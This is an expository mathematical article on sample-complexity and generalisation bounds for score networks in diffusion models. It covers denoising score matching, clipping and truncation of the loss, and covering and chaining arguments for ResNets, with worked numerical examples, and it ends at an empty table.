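# Sample-complexity and generalisation bounds for score networks in diffusion models

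## Score networks, their training loss and the generalisation gap

A diffusion model is a generative model, which uses a finite set of examples, such as photographs, to produce new items that resemble them. A fixed procedure corrupts the training examples with Gaussian noise of varying strength, and a neural network learns to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. At each noised point, the score gives a direction in which the data become more probable. A sampler starts from pure noise and follows the estimated scores back towards clean data. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way.

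The network learns from n examples, but the sampler needs it to be accurate on noised points from the whole data distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training loss averaged over the n examples and the same loss averaged over the distribution. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits this gap, and a sample-complexity bound gives a value of n that is enough to reach a given accuracy. Block, Mroueh and Rakhlin (2020), in *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling*, proved what they believed to be the first finite-sample bounds for networks that learn the score by denoising. Mei and Wu (2023), in *Deep Networks as Denoising Algorithms* (journal version Mei and Wu, 2025, *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*), proved a finite-sample bound for residual networks. They use the usual noising process and loss, with a few simplifications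 that make the statistical analysis tractable.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Let x be a data point with d coordinates, drawn from an unknown distribution. At noise level t, which most authors call time, the noised point is

z = λ_t x + σ_t g, with λ_t = e^(-t) and σ_t² = 1 - λ_t²,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector independent of x. At t = 0 nothing has happened to x. As t grows the signal shrinks and noise takes its place, in such proportions that a coordinate with mean zero and variance one keeps variance one throughout. By t = 3 the factor λ_t is about 0.05, and z is close to a standard Gaussian whatever the data were.

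The same z arises from a process in continuous time, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process dX = -X dt + √2 dB, in which a steady pull towards the origin competes with Brownian motion B. This second description is the one that reveals how to go back. Write p_t for the density of z. The Fokker–Planck equation, which governs how the density of such a process changes, reads

∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(z p_t) + Δp_t.

Run the clock backwards and both terms on the right change sign. The first causes no trouble, since it only reverses the pull. The second becomes -Δp_t, diffusion in reverse, and no random process spreads out by a negative amount. But Δp_t equals ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), so -Δp_t is the same as +Δp_t - 2∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), which is ordinary diffusion plus an additional drift of 2∇log p_t. Hence the process

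dY = (Y + 2 s_{T-t}(Y)) dt + √2 dB, with s_t(z) = ∇log p_t(z),

started from p_T at the highest noise level T, passes through the same densities in the opposite order. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, carries out this calculation for general noise schedules and stresses that the reversed process does not retrace individual paths. It only has the right distribution at each moment, which is all that sampling requires.

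Everything in the reverse equation is known except the score s_t. In practice the sampler also starts from a standard Gaussian instead of p_T and moves in finite steps, and both approximations add error. Lu takes the size of the score error as an input to the sampling theory. The generalisation bounds address the statistical problem of bounding that error from n examples.

The score turns out to be a denoiser in disguise. The density p_t(z) is an average, over data points x, of Gaussian densities with centre λ_t x and variance σ_t². The gradient of each such Gaussian with respect to z is the Gaussian itself times (λ_t x - z)/σ_t². Dividing the averaged gradient by p_t(z) converts the average over all x into an average over the x that could have produced this particular z, by Bayes' rule. In (λ_t x - z)/σ_t² only x is still random, so

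s_t(z) = (λ_t m_t(z) - z)/σ_t², where m_t(z) = E[x | z].

This is Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states for arbitrary signal and noise factors. The denoiser m_t is the expected clean point given the noised one. The formula lets us compute the score from the denoiser, or the denoiser from the score.

A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let x be +1 or -1 with equal chance. Given z, the odds of +1 against -1 are exp(2λ_t z/σ_t²), and the expected value of x is therefore

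m_t(z) = tanh(λ_t z/σ_t²).

Mei and Wu work mainly with Ising models, which are distributions over d coordinates of ±1 with pairwise interactions. The two-point case is the Ising model with a single coordinate. At t = 3 the slope of the tanh at the origin is about 0.05, so the denoiser is almost flat and the score is almost equal to -z, the score of a standard Gaussian. At t = 0.01 the slope is 50 and the denoiser is close to a step from -1 to +1. All the numbers below use an intermediate level, σ_t² = 1/2 (t ≈ 0.35), where signal and noise have equal strength and m_t(z) = tanh(1.41 z).

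### A loss that training can compute

The natural objective for a network f would be the mean squared distance between f(z) and s_t(z). It is of no direct use, as Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, point out, because the true score is unknown and the samples do not reveal it. The standard way round goes back to work by Vincent in 2011. Take a training point x, draw the noise g oneself, form z, and ask the network to predict -g/σ_t from z. Rearranging the definition of z gives

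-g/σ_t = (λ_t x - z)/σ_t²,

and the right-hand side is the quantity whose average, given z, Tweedie's formula computes. So the regression target is wrong for each individual draw and right on average: E[-g/σ_t | z] = s_t(z).

This is ordinary least-squares regression with manufactured labels. The denoising score matching loss, averaged over the whole distribution, is the population risk

R(f) = (1/d) E‖f(z) + g/σ_t‖².

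The factor 1/d follows Mei and Wu, who measure every squared error per coordinate. To see what R measures, write f(z) + g/σ_t as the sum of f(z) - s_t(z) and s_t(z) + g/σ_t, and expand the square. In the cross term the first factor depends on z alone, while the second has mean zero given z, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

R(f) = (1/d) E‖f(z) - s_t(z)‖² + C_t.

The first term is the score error, the quantity the sampler cares about. The second does not involve f at all. Tweedie's formula gives it a readable form:

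C_t = (λ_t²/σ_t⁴) · (1/d) E‖x - m_t(z)‖².

C_t is the rescaled uncertainty about the clean point that remains once z is known. Several clean points could have produced the same z, and no function of z can distinguish them, so no network, however large, can have a population risk below C_t. Block and colleagues proved a version of the identity for general denoising autoencoders, extending Vincent's result for one particular parameterisation.

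The constant cancels in proofs, but in practice it makes the training loss hard to interpret. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observes that the constant depends on the data and the noise level but not on the architecture, that it is positive at every t > 0 unless the data consist of a single point, and that practitioners do not know its value. A network whose training loss has levelled off may therefore be nearly perfect or poor. The paper estimates the constant for image datasets and finds that, for models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss follows a power law in scale more closely once the constant is subtracted.

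In the two-point example, C_t is about 0.90. A network that outputs zero everywhere has population risk 2, so its score error is 1.10. The function f(z) = -z has population risk 1, so its score error is 0.10. The zero network's raw loss is twice that of f, but its score error is eleven times as large.

Unlike in textbook regression, the label noise in this example varies with the input. The variance of the target given z is 2 at z = 0, where the two data points are equally plausible, and about 0.03 at z = 2, where it is nearly certain which data point produced z. Liu, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks*, give this variation as one reason why existing regression theorems do not directly cover score estimation. The other reason is that the inputs z and the targets -g/σ_t are both unbounded.

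### The empirical risk and the ResNet class

With n training examples x_1, …, x_n in place of the distribution, the loss becomes the empirical risk

R̂(f) = (1/(nd)) Σ_i ‖f(λ_t x_i + σ_t g_i) + g_i/σ_t‖².

Mei and Wu draw one noise vector g_i per example and fit a separate network at each noise level that the sampler visits. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which became a standard recipe for practitioners, Ho, Jain and Abbeel instead draw fresh noise at every training step and use one network for all 1,000 noise levels. That network is a U-Net, which compresses an image and expands it again. It predicts g itself, which amounts to multiplying the loss at level t by σ_t². Fresh noise removes part of the randomness in the empirical risk, but the randomness from sampling the n training points remains.

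The minimisation needs a class of candidate functions. Chen and colleagues put two demands on it that pull against each other: the class must be rich enough to contain a good approximation to the score, yet not so complicated that n examples fail to single that approximation out. Mei and Wu's class consists of ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The computation runs

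u_0 = W_in [z; 1]

u_ℓ = u_{ℓ-1} + W1 ReLU(W2 u_{ℓ-1}), for ℓ = 1, …, L

ResN(z) = W_out u_L.

The input map W_in takes the noised point, with a 1 appended to allow for constant offsets, into D dimensions. Each of the L residual blocks has its own matrices W1 and W2. W2 maps the D coordinates to M hidden units, the function ReLU(a) = max(a, 0) acts on each unit separately, and W1 maps the result back to D dimensions. The output map W_out maps the final result back to d dimensions. The network has (2d + 1)D + 2LDM weights. The operator norms of W_in and W_out (the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector) must not exceed a bound B, nor may the sum of the two operator norms in any block. Mei and Wu also clip the network's output to keep the loss bounded.

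A very small ResNet approximates the score well in the two-point example. With D = 3, M = 2 and L = 1, the input map stores z, 1 and 0 in the three working coordinates. The two hidden units compute ReLU(cz + 1) and ReLU(cz - 1), and the block writes their difference into the third coordinate. Subtracting 1 from that difference gives a ramp that rises linearly from -1 to +1 and is flat on either side, which roughly approximates tanh. The output map substitutes this ramp for m_t(z) in Tweedie's formula. This needs no further layers because the formula is linear in the stored quantities. With c = 0.94 the score error is about 0.014, compared with 0.10 for f(z) = -z. The network has 21 weights and satisfies the norm bound with B = 2.83. Even for such simple data, low noise requires large weights. At t = 0.01 the same construction needs an output map of norm 87, because the formula divides by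 σ_t².

The approximation error is the smallest score error any network in the class can reach. For the class with D = 3, M = 2, L = 1 and B = 2.83, it is at most 0.014 at the middle noise level, since the ramp network belongs to this class.

### From the training loss to the score error

The empirical risk minimiser, Ŵ, is the choice of weights in the class with the smallest empirical risk. Let V be the choice with the smallest population risk. V does not depend on the training data, and nobody knows it. Then

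R(Ŵ) - R(V) = [R(Ŵ) - R̂(Ŵ)] + [R̂(Ŵ) - R̂(V)] + [R̂(V) - R(V)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because Ŵ minimises R̂. (Real training may stop short of the minimum, and the shortfall, the optimisation error, would then appear here as a further term.) The first and third brackets are generalisation gaps, up to sign, so neither exceeds the largest gap that any network in the class has. By the loss identity, R(Ŵ) is the score error of Ŵ plus C_t and R(V) is the approximation error plus C_t. The constants cancel, leaving the basic inequality

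score error of Ŵ ≤ approximation error + 2 · max over W of |R̂(W) - R(W)|.

Mei and Wu base their analysis on this inequality. They bound the maximum on the right-hand side with their generalisation theorem for ResNets, and the approximation error with a separate argument about the score. A larger class reduces the approximation error but increases the maximum.

All the quantities can be worked out by hand for a toy training set. Suppose the data are x = +1 with noise draw g = 0.5, and x = -1 with g = 1, and let the class contain only the straight lines f(z) = az with a between -2 and 0. (A ResNet whose blocks are all zero computes functions of this kind.)

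| Network | Empirical risk | Population risk | Gap | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| a = -2/3, the empirical risk minimiser | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| a = -1, the best in the class | 1.06 | 1.00 | -0.06 | 0.10 |

The largest gap in the class is 0.75, at a = 0, so the basic inequality bounds the score error by 0.10 + 1.50 = 1.60. The true error is 0.21, so the bound is valid but very loose. The gap at a = 0 exists only because the two noise draws happened to be smaller than average. Those small draws contribute the same 0.75 to the gap of every line in the class, so their contribution cancels when we compare two lines. The bound is loose because it treats each gap separately and so does not use this cancellation.

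We control the gap for every network in the class, although training returns only one, because that network depends on the data. For a network fixed in advance, R̂ is an average of n independent terms with mean R, so by the law of large numbers the gap is small, typically of order 1/√n. This argument covers the third bracket, where V is fixed, but not the first, because Ŵ is chosen for having the lowest empirical risk on these particular data, which may be partly due to luck. On average over training sets, R̂(Ŵ) is no larger than R(V), while R(Ŵ) is never smaller than R(V), so the minimiser's training loss is on average too optimistic.

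In the two-point example, suppose the class is large enough that its networks can pass through any n points. In one dimension, roughly one hidden unit per example is enough. The noised points z_i are all different with probability one, so some network fits every target exactly and has zero empirical risk. Its population risk is still at least 0.90, because no network's population risk is below C_t. The gap of the minimiser is therefore at least 0.90 for every n, even though the gap of each fixed network with finite risk tends to zero as n grows.

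Drawing fresh noise at each step prevents this failure but not a related one. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that an empirical form of the denoising loss equals, up to a constant, the squared distance to the score of the noised training set, so an unrestricted minimiser reproduces that score rather than the population's. With two possible data points, the difference is slight. If k of the n examples are +1, the minimiser's denoiser is tanh(λ_t z/σ_t² + ½ log(k/(n - k))), which approaches the true denoiser as k/n approaches one half. For photographs, where any training set contains only a small fraction of the possible images, the two scores can differ greatly at low noise.

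What the first bracket needs is uniform convergence: a bound on the gap that holds for all networks in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the data select. For a finite class this is not expensive. If there are K networks and every loss value lies between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) combined with a union over the K networks shows that, with probability at least 1 - η, no gap exceeds

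b √(log(2K/η)/(2n)).

The bound depends on the number of candidates, K, only through its logarithm. At η = 0.05, going from one network to a million multiplies the bound by about 2.2. Neither assumption holds for a score network as it stands. The target -g/σ_t is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so there is no b, and the weights vary continuously, so K is infinite.

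## Truncation: making the training loss bounded

The loss on a single example, (1/d)‖f(z) + g/σ_t‖², has no upper limit, partly because the target is Gaussian. Another reason is that the network's output can be huge even at ordinary inputs, because every residual block can enlarge its input. Under the norm bound B, a block's two matrices can multiply a vector's length by up to B²/4, and the block adds the result to its input, so L blocks can stretch a vector by a factor of up to (1 + B²/4)^L. With ten blocks and B = 2.83, as in the ramp network, that factor is about 59,000.

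Some concentration inequalities are more flexible than Hoeffding's and replace the range b with a condition on the tails. A random quantity Y is sub-Gaussian with parameter v if

E exp(s(Y - E Y)) ≤ exp(s²v²/2) for every number s,

which roughly means that large values of Y are no more common than large values of a Gaussian. The concentration lemma that Mei and Wu use requires this condition. A Gaussian satisfies it, but the square of a Gaussian does not. In the two-point example at the middle noise level, the network that outputs zero has loss 2g², and E exp(2sg²) is infinite as soon as s reaches 1/4. The average loss of this network is 2, but among a million examples the largest loss is typically close to 50.

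This is manageable for one fixed network, because its loss still has exponentially decaying tails, and Bernstein-type inequalities for such tails give a gap of order 1/√n. Uniform convergence is harder because the scale of the tails differs between networks, and the constant depends on the largest scale in the class. A factor like 59,000 would then multiply the whole bound.

### Clipping the denoiser

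The obvious remedy, a cap on the size of f(z), would exclude the right answer. In the two-point example the true score is 1.41 tanh(1.41 z) - 2z, which is itself unbounded. But only the term -2z grows, and that term is a known function of the input. Tweedie's formula gives the same split in general:

s_t(z) + z/σ_t² = λ_t m_t(z)/σ_t².

The right-hand side is the denoiser, rescaled. If the data lie in the cube [-1,1]^d, every data point has length at most √d, and so does m_t(z), which is an average of data points. Mei and Wu therefore clip this part of the output and leave the growing part alone. Their operator P_t turns a network f into

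P_t[f](z) = proj(f(z) + z/σ_t²) - z/σ_t².

Here proj is the projection onto the ball around the origin with radius r_t = λ_t √d/σ_t². It leaves vectors of length at most r_t unchanged and shortens longer ones to length r_t.

Now put P_t[f] into the loss in place of f. Since z = λ_t x + σ_t g, the subtracted term z/σ_t² equals λ_t x/σ_t² + g/σ_t, and so

P_t[f](z) + g/σ_t = proj(f(z) + z/σ_t²) - λ_t x/σ_t² - g/σ_t + g/σ_t

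= proj(f(z) + z/σ_t²) - λ_t x/σ_t².

The explicit noise term has cancelled. Noise still affects the loss through z, but all it can do there is move the projected vector about inside the ball. The vector λ_t x/σ_t² lies in the same ball, because x has length at most √d. Two points in a ball of radius r_t are at most 2r_t apart, hence

0 ≤ (1/d)‖P_t[f](z) + g/σ_t‖² ≤ (2r_t)²/d = 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴.

This bound holds for every network in the class, whatever its depth and weights, and does not depend on the dimension d, but it grows to infinity as the noise vanishes. The factor of 4 arises because the loss is λ_t²/σ_t⁴ times the squared distance per coordinate between the clean point and the network's estimate of it. Both points have length at most √d, so the squared distance between them is at most 4d, or 4 per coordinate.

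At the middle noise level, the limit is 8. For a million clipped networks and 10,000 training examples, Hoeffding's inequality with b = 8 bounds every gap by 0.24 with 95 per cent probability. For the infinite class of ResNets, Mei and Wu's lemma uses 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴ as the sub-Gaussian parameter, which multiplies the whole bound on the gap.

### What clipping does to the network

The true score passes through P_t unchanged. Its rescaled denoiser already lies in the ball, so the projection does nothing, and P_t[s_t] = s_t.

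Clipping may change other networks, but it never makes them worse. Projection onto a ball cannot move a vector further from any point inside the ball. The rescaled true denoiser is inside the ball, so clipping never increases a network's score error, and the approximation error of the clipped class is no larger than that of the original class. The point λ_t x/σ_t² is also inside the ball, so clipping never increases the loss on any training example.

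The projection can even correct much of a network's error by itself. In the two-point example, the zero network gives f(z) + z/σ_t² = 2z before the projection. The projection limits this to the interval from -1.41 to 1.41, and after division by 1.41 the implied denoiser is a ramp with slope 1.41, flat at -1 and +1 on either side. That is close to the true denoiser, tanh(1.41 z), and the score error drops from 1.10 to about 0.02. The improvement is smaller with a large number of independent ±1 coordinates, because the ball restricts only the overall length of the vector. The score error of the zero network then drops only to about 0.27 per coordinate.

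Mei and Wu call the operator a technical detail that practitioners could leave out, since its only purpose is to control the generalisation error. In their algorithm, though, P_t appears both in the training loss and in the score that the sampler uses, so their theorem covers networks trained and run with clipping. A short argument shows that leaving P_t out of training loosens the bound only slightly, provided the network is clipped afterwards. Clipping does not raise the trained network's training loss, which was already no higher than that of V, the best network in the unclipped class. The uniform bound for clipped networks then applies, and the only other generalisation gap to control is that of V, a single fixed network. The argument does not extend to a network that is never clipped, because its output may be enormous at inputs the training data did not cover.

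### Sparse coding, where the data have no bound

The cancellation needs data in a known bounded region. Ising models satisfy this, and so do images with pixel values scaled to [-1,1]. Mei and Wu also treat a model where it fails. In sparse coding, a data point is a combination of J fixed patterns plus noise,

x = Aθ + ε,

where the columns of A are the patterns, each coefficient in θ lies between -κ and κ, and ε is Gaussian with variance τ² in every coordinate. The data point x can be arbitrarily long, but Aθ cannot: its length is at most κ√J ‖A‖, with ‖A‖ the operator norm.

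This suggests treating ε as part of the noise. The noised point is z = λ_t Aθ + (λ_t ε + σ_t g), and the bracket has variance v_t = σ_t² + λ_t²τ². The modified operator adds z/v_t to the output, projects onto a ball of radius λ_t κ√J ‖A‖/v_t, and subtracts z/v_t again. The true score is (λ_t A E[θ | z] - z)/v_t, so it again passes through unchanged. The noise, however, now cancels only in part. With P̄_t for the modified operator,

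P̄_t[f](z) + g/σ_t = proj(f(z) + z/v_t) - λ_t Aθ/v_t + e, where e = (1/σ_t - σ_t/v_t) g - λ_t ε/v_t.

The remainder e is Gaussian, and checking covariances shows that it is independent of both z and θ, so no network can predict it. Squaring the right-hand side produces a bounded term, the term ‖e‖², and a cross term. The ‖e‖² term is troublesome, but it is the same for every network, so Mei and Wu subtract it from the loss before applying concentration. The cross term multiplies Gaussian noise by a vector of bounded length, so it is unbounded but sub-Gaussian, which is enough for concentration.

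In place of λ_t²/σ_t⁴, the bound on the gap then has a factor of order

λ_t² ‖A‖² κ² (1 + τ^(-4)) J/d + (λ_t²/σ_t²)(1 + τ²),

together with an additional log n under the square root. If ε is faint, τ^(-4) is very large. In exchange, the factor grows only like 1/σ_t² at low noise levels, because ε has already smoothed the data.

### Truncation in the proof

Clipping the network is one of several ways to make the problem bounded. In *Shallow diffusion networks provably learn hidden low-dimensional structure*, Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2024) train on the ordinary loss and truncate only in the proof, as do Liu and colleagues. Block and colleagues restrict the function class from the start.

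| Analysis | What it cuts | Does the trained network change? | Cost in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Wu, data in a cube | The denoiser part of the output | Yes, in training and sampling | A factor 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴ |
| Mei and Wu, sparse coding | The same part, with ε counted as noise | Yes, in training and sampling | A factor that depends on the patterns and on τ^(-4), and a log n |
| Block and colleagues | Every coordinate of every permitted function; the proof also confines the samples to a ball | Yes, it must come from the bounded class | A chance of failure, and the squared size of the score in the ball |
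| Liu and colleagues | Large inputs and large labels, in the proof | No | A chance of failure, a bias, and the squared truncation radii |
| Boffi and colleagues | Large data pairs, in the proof | No | A term of order 1/n², and powers of d |

Block and colleagues consider functions whose coordinates never exceed a radius r and which share a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast they can change). They argue that all n noised points probably lie in the ball of radius r. Their assumptions make the score point back towards the origin far from the data, which gives the distribution Gaussian tails. The chance that some sample falls outside the ball is therefore at most of order n exp(-r²/c) for a constant c, so r² only has to grow like log n. Containing 1,000 one-dimensional Gaussian draws with 99 per cent probability takes a radius of 4.4 standard deviations, and containing a million takes 5.7.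 Inside the ball, the size of the score is at most about the Lipschitz constant times r, plus its size near the origin. The square of this quantity multiplies the error bound.

This argument does not fully cover denoising. The main proposition concerns a network fitted to the true score at the training points, which no one can observe. The proof relies on the fitted network having zero empirical error, which holds because the class contains the true score. Block and colleagues extend the result to denoising by what they call the identical analysis, but the true denoiser does not fit noisy labels exactly, so the zero-error step does not transfer as it stands. Their argument bounds the functions and the inputs but leaves the label noise largely untreated.

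Liu and colleagues keep the original training loss and divide the possible input–label pairs into two regions. In the first, ‖z‖ and ‖g/σ_t‖ both stay below chosen radii, and the second contains all other pairs. A constraint on the weights of their shallow networks makes the output grow at most linearly with the input, so the network's output and the loss are bounded on the first region. If all n training pairs fall in that region, the minimiser of the original loss also minimises the truncated loss. The probability that at least one pair falls outside is at most n times the probability for a single pair, and this bound is added to the theorem's failure probability.

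A joint cut on inputs and labels also creates a bias. Score matching works because the average label at each z equals the true score, and the cut can destroy that property. In the two-point example at z = 1, the label is -0.59 if the clean point was +1, which has probability 94 per cent, and -3.41 if it was -1, so the average is -0.74, the true score. Discarding every label larger than 3 in size removes only about 3 per cent of all noise draws, but at z = 1 it removes the label -3.41 and changes the average to -0.59. A network that outputs -0.59 there then has a lower truncated loss than one that outputs the true score.

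Liu and colleagues define Δ as the most that the discarded region can add, for any network in the class, to the expected difference between the network's loss and the true score's loss. Their proof adds Δ to the truncated difference so that its mean cannot be negative, and the final bound on the score error includes a term 8Δ. They show that Δ is at most proportional to the square root of the probability of the discarded region. If the radii are chosen to make this probability 1/n² or less, the truncation bias is of order 1/n up to logarithms, which is too small to affect their leading rate.

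The squares of the truncation radii multiply the estimation error, so larger radii loosen the bound. For one-dimensional data, 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the formula sets the label radius to allow noise draws of up to about 13 standard deviations, although 4.6 would be enough to contain all the draws with that probability. Part of the difference arises because keeping the truncation bias small requires draws outside the radius to be much rarer than 95 per cent confidence does. The rest comes from a loose tail inequality.

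Boffi and colleagues avoid a separate bias term by comparing the losses themselves instead of their differences from the loss of the true score. They study very wide networks with one hidden layer, on data that lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace. They replace a pair (x, z) by zeros whenever it falls outside a high-probability event. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the effect of this replacement is at most the root mean square of the loss times the square root of the probability that the real and truncated data differ. They make that probability n^(-4) for the whole training set, so the replacement adds a term of order 1/n². To bound the score within the subspace on the truncated region at every noise level, they prove that it grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, with a constant that does not depend on t.

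Their sample size grows polynomially with the data dimension d. They note that an earlier analysis from 2023 depended on d only through powers of log d, but it imposed a uniform cap on the network's output. They avoid such a cap because it would be one more setting for practitioners to tune, and they leave open whether the polynomial factors can be removed without clipping.

When the data lie in a known cube, λ_t, σ_t and d determine the radius of P_t in advance, so the objection about tuning mostly doesn't apply. The sparse-coding version is still open to that objection because applying it requires knowing ‖A‖, κ and τ, which describe the distribution the network is supposed to learn.

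## Covering the class of ResNets: how size and depth enter the bound

Clipping gives Hoeffding's inequality the range it needs, b = 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴, but the class still contains infinitely many networks, too many for a union bound. Mei and Wu therefore choose a finite net of networks, spaced closely enough that every network in the class has a near neighbour in the net. For data in the cube [-1,1]^d, they prove that with probability at least 1 - η the largest gap |R̂(W) - R(W)| in the class is at most

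C (λ_t²/σ_t⁴) √( ( [dD + LDM] · [L log(LB) + log(1/λ_t)] + log(1/η) ) / n ).

C is a numerical constant that the paper does not compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The first square bracket is the number of weights up to a constant factor. The second depends on how finely the covering net must divide the range of each weight.

### Nets, unions and chains

The simplest case is a class with a single weight, such as the straight lines f(z) = az from the two-point example, with a between -2 and 0. Suppose the lines are clipped and there are n = 10,000 examples at the middle noise level. Twenty intervals of radius 0.05 cover the range of a. The covering number of a class at a given radius is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover it. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the lines at the centres of the twenty intervals all have gaps of at most 0.146 with 95 per cent probability.

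Every other line is within 0.05 of one of these. Changing a by h changes the clipped loss at a noised point z by at most 5.66|z|h, and |z| averages about 1 or less in both the training set and the distribution. The gap therefore changes by at most about 11.3h, which is 0.57 at h = 0.05. This gives a bound of 0.71 for the whole class, which is poor. Making the intervals 100 times shorter increases the number of centres from 20 to 2,000. This raises the first part of the bound only from 0.146 to 0.190, while the second part, 11.3h, falls from 0.57 to 0.006.

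The estimate 11.3h is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the loss changes in the most harmful direction at every example. The difference between the gaps of two lines is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. For a fixed pair of lines 0.05 apart, this difference is typically no more than about 0.003.

Chaining is a technique that makes use of this. Mei and Wu take it from a lemma that Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved for a different purpose, the training of transformers that learn from examples in their input. (Mei is an author of both papers.) The lemma concerns a class with p parameters and a distance between any two members, and it has three conditions:

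1. Balls of radius Δ can cover any ball of radius r in the class, and at most (2Ar/Δ)^p of them are necessary, for some constant A and every Δ up to 2r.
2. For each fixed network, the loss minus its mean is sub-Gaussian with parameter v.
3. For each pair of networks at distance ρ, the difference between their losses, minus its mean, is sub-Gaussian with parameter Λρ.

If the largest distance in the class is ρ_max, then with probability at least 1 - η no gap exceeds

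C v √( ( p log(2A(1 + ρ_max Λ/v)) + log(1/η) ) / n ).

Mei and Wu's wording of the third condition omits "minus its mean". The condition needs it, since two networks generally have different population risks.

The proof starts with a net of radius r and a union bound over its points, as in the example. It then reaches an arbitrary network W through a chain of networks W_0, W_1, W_2, …, where W_0 is the point of the first net nearest to W and W_j comes from a finer net of radius r/2^j. The gap of W is the gap of W_0 plus the changes along the chain. At step j the weights move about r/2^j, so the loss changes on a scale of about Λr/2^j. The number of possible steps at that level from one point of the first net grows like 2^(jp), up to constants in the exponent, so its logarithm grows like jp. A union bound over these steps limits the change in the gap at step j to a constant times (Λr/2^j)√(jp/n).

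The changes across the infinitely many levels have a finite sum, a constant times Λr√(p/n), because 2^(-j) shrinks much faster than √j grows. Bai and colleagues choose r so that Λr is about v. The chains then add no more to the bound than the first net does, and the logarithm in the lemma equals the log of the number of points in the first net, divided by p.

For sparse coding, Mei and Wu use one very fine net instead of chaining, because the change in the loss involves a product of two lengths with Gaussian tails, and such a product has heavier tails than the third condition allows. They shrink the net's radius in proportion to 1/n, which produces the extra log n in the sparse-coding bound. Bai and colleagues also have a version of the lemma for these heavier tails, which has no log n but adds a second term in which the fraction under the square root appears without the root.

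### Checking the conditions for ResNets

The first condition is a matter of volume. Define the size of a set of weights as the largest of the quantities that B limits. This is a norm, and the class is the ball of radius B around zero in a space of p dimensions, where p is the number of weights. Choose networks from the class one after another, each at a distance of more than r from all earlier ones, until no further choice is possible. Every network in the class is then within r of a chosen one. The balls of radius r/2 around the chosen networks do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius B + r/2. Volume in p dimensions grows as the p-th power of the radius, so the number of chosen networks is at most

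((B + r/2)/(r/2))^p = (1 + 2B/r)^p.

The same calculation works for smaller balls within the class, with A = 2. Mei and Wu take p = 4dD + 2LDM, which is slightly more than the exact number of weights.

Clipping ensures the second condition holds, because a quantity confined to an interval of length b is sub-Gaussian with parameter b/2. Mei and Wu set v to the full length of the interval, 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴, and C absorbs the extra factor of 2.

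The third condition takes more work, and it is where depth does its damage. Consider two networks whose weights are a distance ε apart. Each clipped loss is 1/d times the squared length of a vector, and clipping keeps that vector no longer than 2λ_t√d/σ_t². The difference between two squared lengths is at most the distance between the vectors times the sum of their lengths, and the projection never increases distances. So the two losses differ by at most

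(4λ_t/(σ_t²√d)) · ‖ResN_W(z) - ResN_W′(z)‖.

It remains to see how far apart the outputs can be. One residual block stretches a vector by a factor of at most q = 1 + B²/4, so after ℓ blocks the internal vector is at most Bq^ℓ times as long as the input [z; 1]. Let e_ℓ be the distance between the internal vectors of the two networks after ℓ blocks. The next block stretches the existing difference by at most q. Its own weights also differ between the networks, and this adds at most εB times the length of the vector that enters the block. Therefore

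e_ℓ ≤ q e_{ℓ-1} + εB · Bq^(ℓ-1) ‖[z; 1]‖, with e_0 ≤ ε‖[z; 1]‖.

Solving this recursion and allowing for the two output maps gives

‖ResN_W(z) - ResN_W′(z)‖ ≤ 6LBq^L ε ‖[z; 1]‖.

Mei and Wu omit these steps and give the growth factor as L(B² + 1)^L, up to a constant. For a network with a single block and a large B, this is too small by a factor of about B, but the lemma uses only the logarithm of the growth factor, so the form of the theorem does not change.

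The length of [z; 1] is of order √d and has Gaussian tails, so it cancels the √d in the denominator above. The third condition thus holds with Λ of order (λ_t/σ_t²) L(B² + 1)^L, whatever the dimension. The largest distance in the class is 2B. Inserting everything into the lemma, the quantity inside the logarithm is of order

1 + (σ_t²/λ_t) · BL(B² + 1)^L,

and its logarithm is at most a constant times L log(LB) + log(1/λ_t). This completes the proof.

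The term log(1/λ_t) equals t. It arises because v falls like λ_t² at high noise levels, while Λ falls only like λ_t, so the covering net has to be finer relative to the size of the loss. The effect is harmless because the factor λ_t²/σ_t⁴ in front of the whole bound shrinks much faster than the term grows. At t = 3, the term adds 3 to the second bracket, but the factor is down to 0.0025.

### Depth enters twice

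Each block adds 2DM weights, so the first bracket grows in proportion to L once the blocks hold most of the weights. Each block can also multiply a small change in the weights by q, which makes the sensitivity exponential in L and its logarithm proportional to L. The product under the square root therefore grows like L², apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The bound grows about linearly with depth, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows about quadratically.

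In units of λ_t²/σ_t⁴, the loss of a clipped network is at most 4, and an estimate of zero everywhere has loss 1 for data with coordinates ±1. Take d = 100, L = 5, B = 200 and the smallest widths that Mei and Wu's theorem for Ising models allows, D = 3d = 300 and M = 4d = 400. Suppose we want every gap to be at most 0.1.

With C = 1, the first bracket is 30,000 + 600,000 = 630,000 and the second is 5 log 1,000 = 34.5. Their product is 21.8 million, next to which log(1/η) is negligible. Dividing by 0.1² gives n ≈ 2.2 billion. If the full count 4dD + 2LDM = 1.32 million replaces the first bracket, the answer is 4.6 billion. Mei and Wu's statement leaves that factor of about 2 to the constant C. (A rate of 1/n, which they think localisation might achieve, would reduce 2.2 billion to about 220 million if the rest of the formula stayed the same.)

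| Residual blocks L | dD + LDM | L log(LB) | Examples for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
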